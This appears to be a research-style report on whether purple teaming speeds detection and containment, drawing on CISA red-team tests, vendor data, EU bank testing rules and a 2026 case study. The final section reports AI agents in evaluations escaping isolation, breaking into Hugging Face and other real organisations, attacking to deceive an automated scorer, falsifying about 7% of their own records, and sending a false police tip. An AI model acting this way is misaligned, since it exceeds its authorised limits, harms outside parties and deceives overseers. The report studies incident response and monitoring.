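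False alarms were not the only problem at Organisation A. Its analysts did look at one genuine alert, about a server used to manage other computers. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they couldn't identify the server's owner and dismissed the alert as a false positive. Someone who knew the server might have recognised the problem quickly, but Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) reports that SOC staff and system owners did not communicate with each other.

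Organisation A also had several SOCs, which used different security software and could not see each other's alerts. When an attack moves through such an organisation, each SOC may see one minor alert that looks like a mistake. An analyst who saw all the alerts together might recognise an intruder moving from machine to machine.

Finally, the analysts had limited authority to act and no written procedure for passing a problem to someone who could. Paganini says that they waited by default when they were unsure. This is understandable, since isolating a machine interrupts someone's work, and an analyst who does it without permission may be blamed for a false alarm. CISA wants SOC staff to have "clear authority unhindered by bureaucracy".

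How much authority analysts need depends on the machine. Isolating a workstation by mistake might interrupt one employee's work for an hour, while isolating a central server could stop work across the organisation. Analysts could have standing permission to isolate any workstation, and a named person to call at any hour about a server. Organisation B's defenders later also isolated a machine that connected to the network controlling the water equipment, and blocked a cloud account that the red team had taken over. The press accounts don't include times for those two responses.

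CISA identified these causes after seeing the results, and they all occurred together at Organisation A, so the case can't show which mattered most. Fixing only one might have achieved little, because an analyst with full authority to isolate a machine still has to notice the right alert and know what the machine does.

### Fast containment did not secure the rest of the network

After Organisation B cut off the first intrusion, its trusted agents ran the red team's software on a machine inside the network. This gave the red team the access it would have had if the SOC had missed the attack. The red team then took full control of the network and eventually was able to access every employee's email over the public internet.

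Both organisations ended up fully compromised, but only in Organisation A did the red team get there from its original foothold. Organisation B's quick response would have forced a real attacker to find another way in. Another phishing email or a stolen password might have provided one, and CISA found badly stored passwords and excessive permissions that would then have helped the attacker. Neither organisation had a process for cancelling stolen cloud access tokens, which let an intruder stay signed in without a password.

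The trusted agents helped the red team get past a defence that worked so that it could test the others, a benefit of cooperation that has little to do with response time. If the test had ended when the SOC isolated the third workstation, Organisation B would have received an excellent result and might not have learned about the weaknesses behind that defence. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help by switching off some safeguards.

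### Why the comparison can't settle the case for purple teaming

The contrast is striking, but it comes from only two organisations and three isolation times. The attacks were similar but not identical. For example, Organisation A's phishing emails came from an internal address, which may have made them look more trustworthy. The organisations also differed in sector, security software and number of SOCs. CISA publishes few of its red-team tests, so these two may not be typical.

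CISA did not assign one organisation to purple teaming and the other to work without it. Starks, The Hacker News and WaterISAC do not report whether Organisation B's defenders had trained with a red team before. If they had done so regularly, the case would offer some support for joint exercises. If they never had, it would suggest that a SOC with manageable alerts and permission to act can respond within minutes.

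The explanation is more convincing because the federal agency tested in 2023 had many of the same problems. Its security software raised alerts that nobody acted on, separate teams did not share what they knew, and the SOC lacked the authority to make changes quickly. But CISA ran and interpreted all three tests, so they do not independently confirm the explanation. A stronger test would take organisations with similar problems, give some of their analysts clear authority to isolate machines, give others regular exercises with a red team, and attack all of the organisations again six months later without warning.

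## Do joint exercises shorten detection and response? Exercise data, bank tests and team research

CISA reported faster responses after its SILENTSHIELD work but didn't say how much faster, a figure that companies selling purple teaming do publish. Those companies' figures, the results of Europe's compulsory bank tests and most academic research on how defenders work together all come from ordinary computer networks, not AI systems.

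### The 40 to 60% claim

Praetorian, a security company, says in *What is Purple Teaming?*, a web page last updated in March 2026, that organisations running regular purple team exercises typically cut their mean time to detect by 40 to 60% "for tested attack patterns". It gives no supporting study and doesn't say how many organisations it looked at, over what period, or how long they took to detect attacks beforehand. That starting point matters because a 50% cut from 100 minutes might stop an 85-minute phishing campaign like the one Microsoft describes, but the same percentage cut from ten days would come far too late.

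Praetorian also says that analysts who have taken part in exercises investigate later real incidents 35 to 50% faster. This would be the most useful result because it concerns real attacks, but the only source given is what "organizations report". Praetorian also cites an unnamed "2024 study of Fortune 500 companies", in which companies that held purple team exercises every quarter supposedly detected 73% more attack techniques than comparable companies that relied on an annual red-team test. Even if this is accurate, it compares four events a year with one, so it can't separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of testing more often.

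Praetorian sells purple teaming and gives no data to check, so its 40 to 60% figure is best treated as a sales claim. The company also warns that purple team exercises alone can create false confidence if real attackers use methods that nobody practised. It advises customers to put alert quality ahead of speed, since analysts soon stop trusting an alert that fires instantly but is usually wrong.

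### What 8,300 tests measured

Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, has far more data. In March 2026 it announced results from more than 160 purple team exercises, in which it tested over 8,300 attack techniques, or about 50 per exercise. It compared how often customers' tools recorded an attack with how often they raised an alert (Security Risk Advisors, 2026).

| Technique | What the attacker does | Logged | Alerted |
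|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-the-ticket | Reuses a stolen login ticket to reach other machines | 42% | 16% |
| Bulk SharePoint download | Copies large numbers of files from the company's document store | 70% | 24% |
| Scheduled task | Sets a computer to restart a malicious program at fixed times | 66% | 27% |
| Control over HTTPS | Sends commands to a hacked machine through what looks like normal web traffic | 47% | 10% |

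Assuming every alert also left a log entry, between 59% and 79% of the logged attacks raised no alert. Joint exercises ought to help with this problem, because the evidence is already in the logs and only a rule to detect it is missing. That rule may still be hard to write, since an employee moving a project folder can look much like a thief copying files. Security Risk Advisors also blames the missed SharePoint downloads on a gap in responsibility between compliance staff and the security team.

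These percentages measure how often detection occurred, not how quickly, so an alert after three hours counts the same as one after three seconds.

The firm's main claim is that organisations holding two to four exercises a year "achieved significantly better results". It concludes that a regular programme matters more than an organisation's industry or budget. But its announcement doesn't give the size of the difference, the number of organisations in each group or any response times, and "significantly" may not refer to a statistical test.

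Security Risk Advisors also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *What is a Purple Team Assessment?* recommends at least two exercises a year to begin with, and four for organisations that want more regular benchmarks, which is the same range that did best in the firm's data. The finding could still be true, but an outside researcher would need each organisation's results to check it.

### Purple teaming as a legal requirement

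Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms that the authorities select must undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate each firm's most likely attackers. Regulation Tomorrow reports that they must do so at least every three years. The European Central Bank (ECB) first published its handbook for these tests, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2018, and applies it to the significant banks it supervises (ECB, 2025). The January 2025 update made purple teaming compulsory, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

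Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test in advance. The European Union's technical standards set this timetable:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| For at least 12 weeks | Testers attack live systems and report weekly to the control team and the authority's test managers |
| Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | Testers submit their report, which the control team passes to the blue team |
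| Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | The blue team submits its own report, and both teams replay the attack and hold a purple teaming exercise |
| Within 8 weeks of the authority confirming that both reports are complete | The firm submits a summary and a plan for repairs |

The blue team and the testers choose the topics for the exercise together. The control team organises it, a test manager from the authority advises, and the specialists who researched likely attackers suggest further methods to try. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes several formats. In a tabletop discussion, managers and other non-technical staff can work through what would have happened if an attack had gone further. On live systems, the testers can repeat an attack step by step while the defenders show what they see. The ECB suggests revisiting steps that left no trace in the logs,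 steps that the tools logged but nobody noticed, and alerts that staff mishandled, each of which needs a different fix.

The ECB warns that defenders may find it hard to switch to cooperation right after weeks of fending off an attack, especially if nobody has explained what they are supposed to do. It expects the testers to establish a cooperative tone by explaining their methods fully and acknowledging what the defenders did well.

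Joint work can also begin during the attack phase, but only as a last resort and with the authority's approval. If the defenders have discovered the test, for example, the two sides can switch to "catch-and-release". The defenders tell the testers what they have found, the testers confirm whether it is theirs, and if so, the defenders unblock the affected machine or account so the test can continue.

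The timetable can delay repairs for months. If the testers find a serious weakness on the first day of a 12-week attack, the blue team might not read about it for 16 weeks. If everyone used the full time allowed, the firm would submit its repair plan after 30 weeks, plus however long the authority took to check the reports. The control team would know much sooner, from the weekly updates, and could arrange an urgent fix. But the defenders can't learn from an attack that they don't yet know was a test. This secrecy causes delay, but it shows how the defenders really respond. Any improvement in response times would have to appear in the next attack.

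Nobody has to report whether joint exercises shorten detection and response. The blue team must list the attack steps it detected and supply the matching log entries, and the repair plan must include causes, responsible staff and expected completion dates. Neither document has to include time to detect or time to contain. Authorities might be able to reconstruct some of these times from the timestamps that log entries normally carry, but a timestamp shows when a tool recorded something, not when a person noticed it.

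The ECB says its purple teaming guidance draws on numerous earlier tests, but the guidance contains no figures on response times. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) rules out a pass or fail result, which encourages firms to be open about their weaknesses but leaves outsiders without a simple score to track. Because purple teaming became compulsory only in 2025 and tests are normally three years apart, many firms won't have a second test under the new rules until about 2028.

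### Student teams that talked less and scored higher

Academic researchers have studied teamwork more closely than the vendors have, but mostly within blue teams. For *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (2018), Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues followed eight student teams of eight through a two-day contest in 2017. Each team ran the network of a fictional company while a red team attacked it. The organisers scored the teams on keeping services running, completing urgent office tasks, reporting incidents and resisting the red team. An observer sat with each team and rated its teamwork on 13 statements about topics such as leadership, communication and division of work.

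Teams rated higher for communication and collaboration tended to do better on services and office tasks. A team one standard deviation above average in collaboration scored about 0.65 standard deviations higher on services and 0.74 higher on tasks, but about 0.52 lower against the red team. The ratings showed little sign of a link with incident reporting.

All of these estimates are very uncertain because there were only eight teams, and the 95% range for each one includes zero. When Buchler and colleagues controlled for both experience and the number of roles on a team, collaboration didn't predict any of the four scores. Years of experience was a better predictor of good incident reporting. The abstract overstates these results by listing collaboration among the important predictors of "timely detection and effective mitigation".

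Judges based the incident score on written reports, so it didn't measure speed either. They awarded points for a complete report of what happened, what it affected and how to repair the damage, and none for a vague one. A team that shut out an intruder quickly but reported it carelessly would have scored lower than a slower team that wrote a complete report.

At the same contest a year earlier, the researchers had students wear badges with infrared sensors that recorded how often and how long they interacted face to face. Defense One's *In cyber defense, sometimes communication is overrated* (2018) reported that this contact was a "strong negative predictor" of success. Buchler and colleagues' summary in their later paper is more mixed: teams with less face-to-face contact did better at incident reporting and keeping services running, but worse at the urgent tasks.

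They suggest that the strongest teams had already divided up the work, so each member could get on with their part. Weaker teams may have talked more because nobody was sure who should do what. If so, telling them to talk less would not have helped. The badges also recorded only that people were together, so the data can't distinguish a useful warning from an argument about who should do a task.

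A computer simulation gave a similar result. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) summarises a model of analyst teams in which some ways of collaborating led to better handling of alerts and large teams did worse. The result depends on the behaviour the modellers gave their simulated analysts, so it is weaker evidence than a contest between real people.

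None of this research tests purple teaming directly. Members of one student team share a goal and have similar information, whereas a red team knows things about its attack that the defenders can't work out by talking among themselves. Still, the research is a good reason not to measure progress by the number of meetings. One short call to the right person might have done more than a weekly meeting of 30 people to stop Organisation A from dismissing a genuine alert.

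### How exercise results can mislead

The easiest way to produce a large improvement is to test defenders on what they have just practised. Praetorian is open about this limit on its figure. Security Risk Advisors bases its exercises and benchmarks on a shared test plan that it draws up each year with more than 120 organisations. A shared plan makes organisations easier to compare, but an organisation that has rehearsed it will score better without necessarily being better prepared for other attacks. Google DeepMind had the same problem with its AI model Gemini, when replaying old attacks made the retrained model look much safer than it was.

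Organisations that choose frequent exercises may have been better at detecting attacks from the start. Suppose well-staffed organisations raise alerts on 40% of attack techniques, thinly staffed ones on 15%, and exercises make no difference to either. If 80% of the organisations that exercise often are well staffed, compared with 20% of the rest, the frequent group will average 35% and the others 20%. A vendor could truthfully report that its regular customers did much better, even though the exercises had achieved nothing. Exercises can also look less effective than they are, if organisations book extra ones because they have just had a serious breach.

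Vendors also tend to present better detection as if it were faster response. SafeBreach's *State of the Breach Report* (2026), from another attack-simulation vendor, sorts results into blocked, detected and missed, and describes detection as "visibility, but not protection". *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (2023) gives separate scores for recognising an attack, knowing how to respond and carrying out the response. A team could score very well on recognition and still leave the attacker in the network, much as Organisation A's software raised alerts that led to no response.

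Mean time to detect is also flawed because it normally covers only the attacks that were detected. Suppose a team detects four attacks out of ten, each after 10 minutes. After training, it detects the same four just as quickly and another four after an hour each. Its mean time to detect rises from 10 minutes to 35, although it now detects twice as many attacks. A team could also lower its average by giving up on difficult attacks.

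Finally, an exercise is much easier than a real incident. mnemonic's *Purple Team Part 2*, which draws on a year of running exercises for customers, recommends announcing them in advance. The company tests individual techniques rather than simulating a full attack in real time, which is a sensible way to find gaps in detection. Praetorian goes further and has the red team announce the exact second it ran each technique. But a defender who knows when to look is bound to find the evidence sooner than one with 500 other alerts to check.

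The timing can also be unreliable. mnemonic's testers used to start and stop the clock by hand, and weren't always sure whether they had pressed the button before running a command. They now use software that records the time automatically. A two-minute error hardly matters in a five-month covert test, but it could account for all of an improvement from five minutes to three.

### A study that would answer the question

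A convincing study would need organisations that did not choose their own training, and attacks that none of them had practised. It could run as follows:

1. A red team secretly attacks every organisation in the study to establish how quickly each one detects and contains an intrusion.
2. The researchers sort the organisations into sets of three with similar size, staffing and starting results.
3. In each set, they randomly assign one organisation to purple team exercises, one to a written report from the same red team, and one to training among its own staff. All three spend the same number of hours on the work.
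4. Six months later, a different red team attacks all of them without warning. Half of its techniques come from the exercises, and half are new to everyone.
5. Analysts who don't know which training each organisation received work out when the defenders noticed each attack and when they contained it.

The written report would show how much of the benefit comes from information that a handoff could provide just as well. The staff training would show how much comes from simply spending time on security, or from bringing together colleagues who rarely speak. If the purple group did better only on techniques it had practised, organisations would know they had to keep updating the exercises.

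To compare real organisations fairly, every one of them would have to face the same attack, which is easier to arrange in an exercise. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes an exercise in which professionals on the red team followed a fixed scenario so that five blue teams of learners would face an equal load. Researchers can also publish data from an exercise so that other people can check what happened. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* presents records from a 2019 exercise in Brno, in which five teams of four defended simulated critical infrastructure. A study on real company networks would have to remove a lot of confidential information before publishing similar data.

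The main result could be the share of attacks that each group contained within 24 hours. This would count attacks that nobody noticed as failures, whereas an average containment time would leave them out. The researchers should also record false alarms and needless shutdowns, because a team could contain attacks quickly by isolating every machine that looked slightly odd.

The obstacle is the number of organisations such a study would need. If 40% of organisations contained an attack within a day after ordinary training and 60% did after purple teaming, a study that counted one attack per organisation would need about 97 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nearly 300 covert tests, each done twice, would be very expensive, though testing several attacks at each organisation and using the results from the first round would reduce the number of organisations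 needed.

European regulators could run a cheaper study, since they already require covert tests. They could offer extra purple team exercises to a random selection of financial firms between one compulsory test and the next, and ask all firms to record detection and containment times. Some of the trained staff would have left by the second test, three years later. But it would still be useful to know if the effect disappeared in that time, because many firms may do no more than the law requires.

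For AI products, a company could run the experiment on individual findings. Microsoft's AI Red Team, for instance, could group its findings by severity and by whether they need a filter, a permission change or retraining, then randomly assign half of each group to joint repair, with a red teamer advising the engineers. The rest would go through the usual handoff. Comparing repair times between the two halves would give much stronger evidence than a single success, such as the fix OpenAI made within one business day. Repair time would need to be measured from the red team's first successful attack until a tester who had not helped with the repair could no longer break it with new attacks.

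## The AI agent incidents of 2026: when a security test became a real intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company had not agreed to any test. Both companies later published detailed timelines, so this is one of the few AI cases with a dated, step-by-step record of the response to a real intrusion.

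The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI explains that it ran the test without the safeguards it uses on its public products, because these would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on isolation from the internet to contain the agents. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those running on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the intrusion.

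### From the first warnings to the outside review

The dates below come from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages on an internal server and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this |
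| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network | OpenAI's responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert follows an outage of the internal server | Responders find that agents have taken control of the server and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice |
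| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts it off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | OpenAI |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI's security staff investigate |
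| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies realise that they are investigating the same attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public | OpenAI |
| 29 July | Outside researchers start work at OpenAI's offices | METR and Redwood Research |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish separate reports | All three organisations |

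OpenAI's time to detect depends on which event counts as the start. The 19 July alert came eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access, and just over eight days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. Detection was quick if measured from late May or 27 June, because someone at OpenAI saw part of the problem almost at once, but the company did not treat it as an emergency.

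The incident's time to contain is also ambiguous. A manager could report it as under six hours or as ten days, depending on which step counts as containment. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents took over more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but it did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

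Neither figure measures the harm to Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion into its systems six days before OpenAI's alert. The alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own network that OpenAI says played no part in the break-in. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover what its agents had done.

OpenAI responded quickly to the second alert in early July, taking the compromised server offline that day and having a rebuilt one running early the next morning. But less than 47 hours later, agents had used the rebuilt server to reach the internet by another route. OpenAI had closed only the paths it knew about, much as a developer might block one wording of a jailbreak but not others of the same kind.

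### Why the June alert did not stop the test

The 27 June alert prompted responders to investigate. They connected the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Three weeks before OpenAI stopped the evaluation, responders had most of the facts they needed. The on-call staff advised letting the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why.

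One likely reason is that the explanation was reassuring. In conventional red teaming, if deconfliction shows that suspicious activity comes from a test, the defenders can usually relax. On 27 June the activity did come from an authorised test, but it had gone beyond the test's authorised limits. Agents told to hack something set off hacking alerts even when they behave properly, so responders also needed to know which machines the agents were supposed to attack.

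The evaluators were the people most likely to know that, because they had chosen the tasks and the limits, but the security staff received the alarms. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation that their agents were doing anything unintended or dangerous. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders in charge of detection and response did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week earlier.

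Neither the security staff nor the evaluators could have solved the problem alone. Security staff could block a network route, but they couldn't remove the agents' reason to look for another one. Some of the ExploitGym tasks appear to have been impossible, and Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22%. Only the evaluators could remove those tasks or tell the agents to give up after a certain point. A purple team arrangement might have put an evaluator on the 27 June call. That person could have said within minutes that agents in separate runs should not be talking to each other.

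An evaluator who stops a run loses time and data, and an on-call responder who stops one without good cause has to explain why. Hugging Face, which was outside OpenAI, had the most to lose if the run continued but had no say in whether to stop it. Unlike the organisations that CISA tested, it had no insiders who knew what was happening, because nobody had planned to test it.

All three of OpenAI's alerts came on weekends, and the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. This may be a coincidence, and OpenAI does not blame staffing, but a response plan that works only when the right specialists are at work would have failed four times in a month.

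### How Hugging Face detected and investigated the attack

Hugging Face's response was much faster. The first confirmed leak from its systems was at 04:38 on 11 July, and the last attacker action it recovered was at 14:14 on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access. Detection and containment together took about 58 hours. The published accounts don't make clear how much of that time passed before anyone noticed the intrusion.

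Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with the discovery. The company uses a language model to separate security alerts from everyday noise, and a pattern among several alerts revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that, according to the company's later technical account, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not given enough priority or connected in time. The two accounts can both be true if the system eventually connected the alerts, but did so late. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

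The volume of the agents' activity made detection harder. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, most of which achieved nothing but helped hide the ones that worked. A human intruder would need weeks to attempt that many, giving defenders more time to notice. Organisation A's analysts in the CISA tests faced a similar problem, but there ordinary business activity obscured the attack.

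The investigators also used AI to reconstruct what had happened. They first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but lost time when the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights it could download and run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would normally take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before an incident. Safeguards that stop attackers may also stop the blue team during an emergency, a problem that red teams seldom measure. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models' cyber abilities.

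The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, but they also took internal credentials and source code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the attack to the police.

### Two companies, one attack

Between 13 and 20 July, Hugging Face had a record of the attack but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI didn't know there had been an attack, even though it had the attackers' own records. It first wrote to Hugging Face about the incident as a worried customer.

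OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection almost by accident. While investigating the 19 July alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It also told OpenAI that its evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server.

It isn't clear when Hugging Face found that name or recognised whose server it was. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. If the server name was already in the evidence when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, one conversation between the two security teams could have settled the matter three days sooner. The intrusion at Hugging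 Face was already over by then, but the conversation could have prevented some of the later damage at OpenAI, where the agents were still active.

The sources disagree about the date of the first contact. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) quotes people who put it on or around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had called the FBI. These people may mean the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility rather than the customer enquiry. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

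OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" (OpenAI, 2026). This was true of the 19 July alert, but OpenAI left out that the discovery came about a week after the break-in. Readers had no way to know this until Reuters reported it four days after the statement.

### What the outside review covered

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The company gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that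 about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to steal the test's solutions, as OpenAI's July statement had described. The agents could already produce the required answers within hours of starting the board, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. Evaluators therefore also have to consider what agents do when they think they will be marked as cheats. Moving the solutions somewhere safer might have been enough if the agents had only wanted the solutions.

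The most worrying finding for incident responders is that agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the records the researchers checked. Investigators normally treat an agent's record as a reliable account of what it did, but here they also needed logs from systems the agents could not alter, such as Hugging Face's.

The review has clear limits. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and describe those agents as often unreliable. They took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use, and the company could remove non-public information from the text. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they thought about whether harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement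 calls during editing, although they stand by their findings. (METR's contact with OpenAI staff later figured in a dispute over the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers.)

The bigger gap is the review's scope, which ended at 13 July and excluded OpenAI's handling of the alerts, its investigation and its planned repairs. The account of who knew what on 27 June and 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped to check key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI and its lawyers. The most important question for teamwork is whether anyone consulted the evaluators before the on-call staff let the run continue, and no independent reviewer has published an answer.

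Delangue thinks the failure was more basic. He told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring" and that he did not know why leading labs weren't doing it. He also asked OpenAI to publish redacted records of the agents' activity. OpenAI says it did monitor its models' reasoning before the incident, but mainly when staff used them for coding, not during research tests.

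### Response times in the other incidents

The Hugging Face case prompted other organisations to look at their own tests, and several found intrusions. Their response times are reported in less detail and do not all measure the same thing.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to contain | When the outside party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July escape | 11.5 days from renewed internet access | First runs stopped after 5 hours 34 minutes; full shutdown took days | Hugging Face learned the source on 20 July |
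| UK AISI's cyber test | About three days at most | About one hour | OpenAI heard on 3 August, six days after detection |
| Irregular's cyber tests | Not published | Not published | OpenAI heard on 29 July |
| Claude's false police tip | Up to about two months, including reporting | Nothing left to stop | Philadelphia police heard after about two months |

UK AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but the agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

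The test began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It isn't clear when the agents first broke the rules, so three days is an upper estimate of how long detection took. According to OpenAI's post about outside testers (2026), UK AISI stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. This was the fastest containment in any of these cases, but it depended on general security monitoring. The institute had no system built to watch the test as it ran, so it might have missed agents that did harm without moving much data.

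The hour also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's five and a half, because it runs until the activity was under control, while OpenAI's figure runs only until responders began to stop it. This makes OpenAI's figure look better than it should. However, OpenAI's agents had taken over parts of the company's own infrastructure, and switching off a test would not have removed them. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

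Irregular, a private company that tests models for several AI developers, had meant to keep its agents offline. A configuration mistake connected them to the internet, and in one exercise the invented target had the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular reported this to OpenAI on 29 July and said none of the problems was still active. OpenAI's post doesn't give the date of the intrusion or identify who noticed it, so neither response time can be calculated. Semafor reports that models from Meta and Anthropic had also compromised outside organisations in Irregular's tests, and that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

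After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three in which the model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three involved Irregular's test environment. Time to contain is not a very useful measure here, because the runs had ended before anyone knew about the intrusions. Anthropic might not have looked without the news about OpenAI, and a random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of the three.

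The slowest known response was to a much smaller incident. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Fortune reported that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Better monitoring would have helped if Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, but not if it noticed early and spent the remaining weeks deciding what to do. Since there was nothing to contain after the form was sent, the only useful response was to tell the police quickly.

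In the two cases with figures for both, the problem took days to find and hours to stop. A company that cut its containment time from five hours to one, but still needed eleven days to notice the problem, would hardly have changed the outcome. Hours still matter because the agents work so fast. According to Willison's timeline, they went from one compromised program to full control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

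### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August plan addresses both kinds of delay. The company is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

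The last rule may be the most important. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, such a run should stop unless someone can show it is safe, and the research team must take part in the decision. This is close to a standing purple-team arrangement for emergencies. It also gives responders the clear authority that Organisation A's analysts lacked.

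OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it made that estimate, so it is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident. A page would also have helped only if somebody acted on it, and in June somebody investigated but took no action.

The rule will take up a lot of staff time if the monitor often raises false alarms. The July experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. At one false alarm per thousand runs, staff would get 20 urgent pages over 20,000 runs and spend ten hours resolving them at 30 minutes each.

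Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems triage almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and some can trigger limited automatic responses. People still make the decisions with serious consequences. Hugging Face's experience suggests that AI triage can help distinguish a real attack from the noise. It would not have helped much on 27 June, because human responders had already understood the alert fairly well.

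In November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI announced a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. If the system had existed on 19 July and staff had taken just as long to give the order, the response would still have lasted more than five hours. Together with the two 30-minute targets, the system could bring the whole sequence down to about an hour, roughly what UK AISI achieved. Stopping a model's output also leaves any stolen passwords and new accounts in place, so responders would still have to clean up.

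According to the same announcement, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment around its research systems, and its most advanced training runs have no live internet access. The announcement followed another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The August measures had evidently not closed every route, but the prompt pause was a better response than the one in June.

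Continual testing would address the mistake OpenAI made in early July, when it repaired the server and restarted the tests, and agents found another way out within two days. An attacking model could have spent those days looking for that route under supervision. But it might have the same blind spots as the agents, just as GPT-Red might share blind spots with the models it attacks, so outside testers should attack the containment too.

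### From tabletop exercises to the October 2026 key practices

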